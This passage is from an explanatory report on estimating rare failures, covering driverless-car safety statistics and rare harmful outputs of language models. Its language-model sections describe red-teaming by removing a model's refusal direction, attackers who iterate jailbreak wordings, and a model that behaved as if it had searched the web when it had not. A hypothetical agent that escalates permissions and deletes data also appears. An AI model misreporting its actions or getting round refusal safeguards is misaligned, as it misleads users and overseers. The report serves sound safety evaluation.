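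Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet with 43 deaths would need to drive 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20 per cent below the human one. Its observed death rate would then be only a twentieth of the human rate. Under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely, the fleet would need 6.4 billion miles. Few regulators would insist on 79 billion, and an assessor who could rule out the extreme prior, for example by defending a higher *p*_l, would need fewer miles.

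### Reliability from an operational profile

For a classifier, part of the evidence for a prior could come from the reliability model of Dong and colleagues. Their formula for the error rate is an integral over every possible input, weighted by the operational profile. To calculate it, they divide the inputs into small cells and replace the integral with a sum:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong.

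Their first example is a classifier that labels points in a square. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that each cell has only one correct label. This gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250). They estimate the operational profile by smoothing the collected data into a continuous density. Then they draw random points in every cell and count how many the classifier mislabels. If a cell contains data with conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as wrong.

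The weighted sum came to 0.0049, or about one error in 200. Without the weights it was 0.0030. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where most of the inputs also fell.

An ordinary test on held-out data had given an error rate of 0.018, nearly four times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its label. But their method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. Under that assumption, both figures estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them is a reason for caution. One possible cause is that the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct in any cell that contains no data. If the classifier mislabels the entire cell, the method records no errors there.

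The stated margin of uncertainty also looks too small. The upper bound at 97.5 per cent confidence is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. This bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure listed as the variance, but the formula requires the standard deviation. If the listed figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. Dividing each axis of a cube into 250 parts gives 15.6 million cells. Each image from the underwater vehicle consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two would give a number of cells that is 59,000 digits long. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each one, and they estimate the operational profile in the compressed space. Each of the underwater vehicle's images is compressed to eight numbers. They then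 test the classifier on small variations of a random sample of the collected images and take a weighted average of the results.

This makes the calculation feasible, and the estimates stabilise as the sample grows. But it covers only the neighbourhoods of images already collected. If none of those images shows a pipe covered in weed, the sum leaves that case out. One of the method's seven assumptions is that the data represent real use. This assumption often fails because developers collect similar numbers of images of every object to help training. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or updating the profile during operation.

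### Updates, new places and related tests

A test record is evidence about one version of a system in one set of conditions. Retraining the system changes the λᵢ in the sum, and moving it to another city changes the Opᵢ. After either change, the old record is still useful, but only to the extent that the assessor has reason to think the new system is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much it counts. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death that the 90 per cent prior required. The table shows how many more such miles version B needs before the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it is as safe as a human driver:

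| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | 170 million |

The figures are the same if B is the old car in a new city. With one per cent of doubt, B must drive more than a quarter of the original mileage. At 80 per cent confidence, B needs more miles than A did from scratch, because the assessor was 90 per cent sure of A's design and has made no such statement about B's. An assessor with equally good evidence about B's design should use it directly.

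All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the delivery company gets its 3,000 tests by driving past the same 300 obstacles ten times. If the detector gives the same result for each obstacle on every pass, the company has only 300 independent tests, and the bound is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that even a slight doubt about whether test outcomes are independent can be serious. Its model adds the probability that one failure follows another, and the assessor states how likely it is that outcomes cluster. In one example, the assessor is 75 per cent sure that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Successful tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but after enough of them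 that confidence starts to fall.

A very long clean record can be evidence that the tests are flawed. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests in a row. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands, but whose tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail together, has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing all million. The clean record is therefore evidence for the worse system with the useless tests. In practice, the tests might all be too easy, or the test equipment might not register failures.

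If the system might have no faults at all, a long clean record no longer lowers confidence, but testing alone can raise it only so far. An assessor who is 70 per cent sure that a system has no faults, and who puts the chance of clustering at 5 per cent, can never get above 93 per cent confidence this way. A few isolated failures can remove this limit, because they prove that the tests can detect failures. Engineers can get similar reassurance with less effort by planting known faults and checking that the tests catch them.

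### The driverless-vehicle record

When the RAND study appeared, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis and publishes their crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The company weights the human crash rates towards the districts where its own cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

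| Severity | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With three failures, the upper bound on the rate is 7.8 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 per million miles, which is still 86 per cent below the human rate. Chance cannot explain the fleet-wide difference at any of these three severities, so any remaining doubt is about whether the comparison is fair.

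Several checks suggest that the comparison between Waymo and human drivers is broadly fair. The human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, but a study of insurance claims also compared Waymo with drivers of the latest cars. Over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than those for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than those for drivers of the latest cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. This reduction is smaller, but it also covers milder crashes.

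Injury figures are harder to interpret because a taxi on its way to a customer has no passengers who could be injured. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes were unoccupied, which accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in how often a crash injured someone. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

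The benefit also depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually in front. On roads where rear-end crashes make up more of the total, the overall reduction would probably be smaller.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The 82 and 95 per cent figures therefore describe a series of systems, and applying them to the latest release assumes that it is no worse than its predecessors. A new release can soon build its own record on ordinary injuries, since human drivers would have about 38 such crashes in ten million miles. Serious injuries are rarer, so a record on them takes longer to build. The cars in Atlanta had none in 8.6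 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two, with a 15 per cent chance of none. By the rule of three, the Atlanta cars would need nearly 14 million miles without a serious injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is below the human one.

The record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The fleet has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and a single, unchanging system. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over the same distance.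 The fleet would have just enough miles to show a lower death rate if it had no deaths, but would need between 340 and 430 million if it had one.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, unless the few serious crashes that remain are much deadlier than those of human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations only test the software in situations that have killed people, so they cannot measure how often it would cause a fatal crash of a kind that human drivers do not have.

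## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below three in a million. That is a weak guarantee for a popular language model, which may answer billions of queries a day. Suppose the true rate is one in ten million. A million tests would probably all pass, yet a billion uses would produce about 100 failures. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

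1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 10⁻⁷ this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use. More testing improves the estimate only slowly, and developers would need a billion tests, as many as the uses in deployment, to measure this rate to within about 10 per cent. Analysts instead make failures artificially common in tests and correct the estimate afterwards, or extrapolate from cases that came close to failing.

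### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst draws *N* samples from a distribution *q* in which failures are frequent, instead of from the true distribution *p*. Each failure then counts as the ratio of its true probability to its sampling probability:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ F(*y*ᵢ) × *p*(*y*ᵢ)/*q*(*y*ᵢ)

Here F(*y*) is 1 if outcome *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise. If *q* makes a failure a thousand times more common than it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages to the true probability, as long as *q* can produce every failure that could really happen.

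Suppose the delivery vehicle hits an obstacle only if its detector misses three pictures in a row, and it misses each picture independently one time in 100. The true probability of a collision is then one in a million. In simulation, the engineers raise the miss rate to one in two, so one run in eight ends in a collision. To correct for the higher miss rate, they weight each collision by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand runs produce about 125 collisions, and the estimate is 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, which is one in a million. Its typical error is about 8 per cent. Plain simulation would need more than 140 million runs to be as precise.

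Now suppose that the detector's software also freezes in one run in 100,000, which always causes a collision. The engineers have not thought of this, so the simulation leaves freezes at their true rate. The true probability of a collision is now 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In 99 per cent of cases, the thousand runs contain no freeze and the estimate stays near one in a million, an eleventh of the true value. In most of the remaining cases, there is a single freeze, which has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, some 90 times the true value. The method is still right on average, but it almost always gives an answer that is too low.

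They would see no sign of this in the sample, because all 125 collisions have the same weight and the result looks precise. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that, for language models, a sample's weights cannot show that the sampling covers failures the sample does not contain.

### A simulated braking test

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies the method to an automatic brake. In the simulation, one car follows another at 70 kilometres an hour, 15 metres behind. The front car stops abruptly, and the car behind has to detect it and brake. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

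The obstacle detector was trained on photographs of real traffic, and simulated images look so different that its errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on real ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore replaced the camera and detector with a perception error model, which serves the same purpose as the confusion matrix for TaxiNet. This small neural network uses an obstacle vehicle's type, position, angle and how much of it is hidden to predict the chance that the detector will detect it. They trained the network on the detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real images.

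A crash requires a long run of misses, and nobody knew in advance which sampling distribution would produce realistic ones. The method is therefore adaptive, learning the distribution in stages. A second network sets the chance of a detection according to the distance between the cars. In each of ten rounds, Innes and Ramamoorthy ran 100 simulations, picked out the most dangerous few, and retrained this network to make similar runs more likely. The early rounds needed only runs in which the cars came closer than usual, even if none crashed. By the end, the network kept the chance of detecting the front car almost normal at a safe distance and lowered it as the gap closed.

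In the final 100 runs, 52 ended in a crash, and reweighting them gave a crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. At the estimated rate, it would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one, compared with about 1,100 for the adaptive method. The estimate is rough. It is an average over ten repetitions, and its standard error is three quarters as large as the estimate, which suggests that one or two repetitions supplied most of the total.

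A cruder sampling distribution gave a much worse estimate that looked more precise. It gave the simulated detector a 50 per cent chance of detecting the front car at any distance. Of 100 runs, 77 ended in a crash, but the estimated crash probability was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of only 18 per cent. In these crashes, the detector typically missed the front car repeatedly while it was still too far away to matter, which the real detector would hardly ever do. The most likely kind of crash, in which the detector works until the cars are close and then fails, almost never occurred in the simulations. With 1,000 runs the estimate rose to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴, still 29 orders of magnitude below the adaptive estimate. Many observed failures and a small standard error therefore do not prove that the sampling distribution is good.

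Nobody can check the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ against real crashes, and it is far below the level at which NASA calls a probability fictitious. The model assumes that misses in successive pictures are independent, given the position and type of the vehicle. If the detector never recognises a certain unusual trailer, and the car meets that trailer in one in a billion of these situations, that alone would make a crash 200,000 times as likely as estimated.

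### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse the same request a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

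To estimate these probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing requests, and partly remove it. For a query *c*, the estimated risk from *k* answers is

Q(*c*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ h(*x*ᵢ, *c*) × *p*(*x*ᵢ given *c*)/*q*(*x*ᵢ given *c*)

where *p* is the original model, *q* is the unsafe version, and h is 1 if a separate judge model rates the answer *x*ᵢ as harmful. Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes and the product gives the probability of the whole answer. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they can blend the unsafe version with the original or let it write only the first few words.

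Angell and colleagues' estimates broadly agreed with those from plain sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They say that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful one. But the plain-sampling estimates came from 10,000 answers, which would include one harmful answer on average at that probability, so the comparison is a weak check on the rarest cases. It cannot check their lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query.

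Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, down to one in a billion, by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently. They created the unsafe version by retraining the model's weights, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. For the presence of particular words or word fragments, at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, 95 per cent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

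Retraining needs a reward signal that is available before any failure has occurred. For a failure in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any attempt to delete data. This also encourages harmless attempts by agents without permission, which wastes samples but does not bias the result. A signal that omits one way of deleting data is more harmful, because the retrained model may then almost never delete data that way.

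Other methods do not need an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model and shifts effort towards partial answers that are more likely to lead to the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to a rare event into a series of thresholds and multiplies the chances of passing each one. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for six thresholds, the final probability is one in a million, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten.

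Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. Their prompts were strings of word fragments generated from random numbers, so they present the figures as a way to compare models rather than as rates to expect in use.

### From tested queries to new ones

A precise estimate for one query can be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ways. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent when the wording changed.

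They then used the 7,725 rewritten queries to test whether risk on some queries predicts risk on others. They put a random 30 per cent into an evaluation set and the other 70 per cent into a "deployment" set. Let G(τ) be the share of evaluation queries whose risk is no higher than τ. The chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a higher risk is then

1 − G(τ)^*n*

This is the formula for the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses, with "failure" replaced by "a query riskier than τ". Estimating the risk for the whole collection takes about 3.9 million answers per model at 500 answers per query, compared with 77 million at 10,000 answers per query.

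The predictions closely followed the results for the deployment set, although Angell and colleagues show this only in a graph and report no average error. The test was fairly easy, since each request had 25 versions that were split at random, and practically every request had versions in both sets. Because G comes directly from the evaluation queries, the formula assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the worst one already tested, however large *n* is.

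### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go beyond the worst query tested by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each query they measure *p*, the probability of a bad output, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. The highest score among *n* queries should be close to the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so they set S to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

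ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The published formula has the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

In terms of probabilities, the line means that the exponent shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line continues the pattern:

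| Share of queries | *p* is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.065 | Forecast |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measured values. If the second measurement had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for one query in a million would have been about 0.012, less than a fifth of the original forecast.

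The reason for expecting a straight line is a theorem about the largest of many independent values. Suitably rescaled, it tends towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share above ψ is

S = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

and μ and β are constants. When ψ is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Therefore log S ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. The scores themselves need not follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the largest of many does. To explain why they expect this distribution and not one of the other two, Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with the steady improvement of language models as training grows. That makes the line a reasonable guess, which data have to confirm.

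Their main test used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

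The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. To save computation, these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes basing the forecast on more accurate probabilities for individual queries.

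None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 evaluation queries to a billion would take six. Forecasts on real prompts have failed over much smaller extrapolations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

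Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three main parts. Random variation in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The third part arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

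A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict how the model responds to those attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its highest scores follow the line. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in that experiment, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they used a method that changed the model as little as possible. They prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

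### When use differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the queries tested. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by testing on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

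One forecast was much less accurate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the test software and the live system. It did not come from extrapolating to rare events, because this behaviour was common enough to count directly. For rarer failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, but warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that a new capability makes possible.

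Attackers violate the assumption that test queries resemble deployment queries, because they keep changing their queries until one works. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. Suppose one query in ten million comes from somebody who has found a wording that works half the time. A billion queries would then include about 100 of these and produce about 50 bad outputs, while a million queries from last month's traffic would probably include none. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes once the deployment is large enough.

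The estimates also depend on the method used to identify bad outputs. If a judge model wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail at that rate. For a model that truly fails once in ten million answers, false flags would outnumber real failures by about 100 to 1. A correctly flagged answer also may not lead to harm, since that depends on what people and institutions do with it.

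## General-purpose models whose surroundings are people and institutions

When a language model gives somebody harmful help, the damage depends on whether that person acts on it, whether the attempt works and whether anyone stops it. The surrounding system is then society, which is much harder to model than a car or a taxiway. The delivery vehicle meets 100 obstacles a year however good its detector is, but people attempt more fraud when a model makes it easier, so the model changes its own demand rate. Attackers who fail also try something else, and defenders close the gaps that attackers have used. Data are sparse, because the worst events have never happened and reports of lesser ones often omit what the AI did. Many of these harms predate the model, and some would occur without it.

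### Harm with and without the model

For a general-purpose model, the most useful meaning of "contribution" is therefore the difference between two worlds:

contribution = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 50 times a year and succeed 2 per cent of the time. After a new model comes out, they make 60 attempts a year and succeed 3 per cent of the time. The expected number of successes rises from 1.0 to 1.8 a year, so the model adds 0.8. If all the criminals now use the model, it plays a part in 100 per cent of the successes, although 1.0 of the 1.8 would have happened anyway.

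Incident reports usually give the share of the work that AI did. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-sponsored espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations. That figure measures how the attackers divided the work, not how many of the same targets they would have reached without AI.

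The 0.8 in the example has three parts:

| Change | Calculation | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts alone | 10 × 2% | 0.2 |
| Higher success rate alone | 50 × 1% | 0.5 |
| Both together | 10 × 1% | 0.1 |

The last 0.1 comes from extra attempts that succeed only because the success rate has also risen. The arithmetic doesn't determine which cause to credit, so the analyst needs a convention. Crediting the 0.1 to the success rate gives 0.2 for the attempts and 0.6 for the success rate, while crediting it to the attempts gives 0.3 and 0.5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits it equally and gives 0.25 and 0.55. A developer choosing a safeguard can avoid the question by calculating how many successes each one would prevent. Preventing the extra attempts would prevent 0.3 successes a year, and restoring the old success rate would prevent 0.6. These add up to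 more than 0.8 because both include the same 0.1, much as the fault-tree shares of the detector and its guard overlapped.

The same difficulty arises when two companies offer equally helpful models. Withdrawing one changes nothing, because criminals switch to the other. Each company can therefore truthfully calculate a contribution of zero, although withdrawing both models would prevent 0.8 successes a year. An analyst has to specify whether "without the model" means without this product or without any AI of its kind. The analyst also has to account for defenders who use the model. If it helped them halve the new success rate to 1.5 per cent, the 60 attempts would produce 0.9 successes, and the model's contribution to the risk would be slightly negative.

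An increase from 1.0 to 1.8 expected successes a year is also hard to see in the record, because there is still a 46 per cent chance of no more than one success in a year with the AI model, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more without it. Larger effects are easier to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, analysts know to review the risk model. For smaller effects and for events that have never happened, analysts have to build up the estimate from its parts.

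### Severity and likelihood in bands

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues is the broadest of three published methods. Assessors start from four groups of "aspects": the model's capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society where harm could occur. For each aspect, they ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm from competence, where the model succeeds at something nobody should want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful.

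For each hazard, assessors write a pathway from the model to the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a medical model makes slightly biased diagnoses. The errors accumulate as more doctors use it and spread as other hospitals adopt similar models. Medical practice then adapts to the tool, and one group of patients ends up with systematically worse care, even if no single diagnosis looks like an accident.

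The assessors estimate a probability for each step, given the steps before it. A simple version is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.01, the result is 0.0018 over the period of the assessment. The assessors place this in a likelihood band that runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and place the harm in one of six severity bands. A table then converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Two of its rows, turned on their side, look like this:

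| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Risk level at 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | 7 | 5 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 8 | 7 |

If the harm in the example were 1,000 deaths, the scenario would be at level 5.

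Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten, but the severity bands widen from a factor of 20 for the lowest band to more than 140 for "extreme". A risk level is therefore a rough rank. Multiplying the limits of the likelihood and severity bands gives a range of 0.2 to 5,000 expected deaths for scenarios at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues made the bands wide deliberately, because they prefer a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one.

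The output is a report card showing the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Using the highest level prevents harmless scenarios from diluting a dangerous one, but a model with thirty scenarios at level 5 gets the same mark as a model with one. A separate table counts the scenarios. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the card shows the highest well-justified estimate.

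The card shows absolute risk, not how much of that risk the model adds. An assessor could fill in a second card for the world without the model and compare the two, but the bands are too wide to show most differences. For example, a model that raises the chance of a disaster from one in 500 to one in 200 leaves that chance in the same band.

The only numbers published so far are those on the scales. Wisakanto and colleagues present their workbook as groundwork for future assessments, and the version on the project's web page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, is an alpha from November 2024. Specialists who reviewed the method liked how it breaks up complex scenarios, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start.

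### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

The research organisation SaferAI studies fewer scenarios in more detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, each for a particular kind of attacker and target. In each one,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

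To get a baseline without the model, they first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking ability. Once experts have linked each level of difficulty to estimates of these factors, an analyst can enter a new AI's benchmark score and get a new estimate of damage.

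An attack succeeds only if every step does. Multiplying the steps' average success rates gives too low a figure, because an attacker who manages one step is probably skilled and likely to manage the next. Suppose half the attackers complete each of three steps 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Each step's average success rate is 50 per cent, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent, but the true rate for the whole attack is 36.5 per cent. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given success in the previous one. In this example, that would give 33.6 per cent, which removes most of the error.

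SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again, as in the Delphi method, a long-established way of collecting expert judgement.

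Murray and colleagues turned each answer into a probability distribution. For a quantity such as the number of attempts, the average of the distribution is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

where *a* and *b* are its limits and *m* is the most likely value. If the limits are 40 and 200 and the most likely value is 60, the average is 80. The long upper tail raises it well above the best guess. A computer then drew values for all the factors many times and calculated the yearly damage each time. Every draw took all its values from the same expert. This preserves the difference between an expert who is pessimistic about everything and one who is not, and it makes the final range wider than mixing their answers would.

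In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. This AI could solve tasks about as difficult as those the best systems of that time could solve, and those systems completed 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The estimates were significantly higher again for an AI that could reliably solve every task, and AI in late 2026 is probably closer to that level than to the first. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

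Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed the expert's distance from the group average, since someone who disagrees with the group has a reason to give a wider range. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

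Human experts covered only the ransomware scenario because the process takes weeks or months. To produce estimates for all nine scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though it had been told that such an AI could solve the easier ones too. If the human experts are nearer the truth, the model's results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

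The method suits harms with a clear sequence of events. SaferAI does not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues tries to cover.

### Thresholds and Bayesian networks

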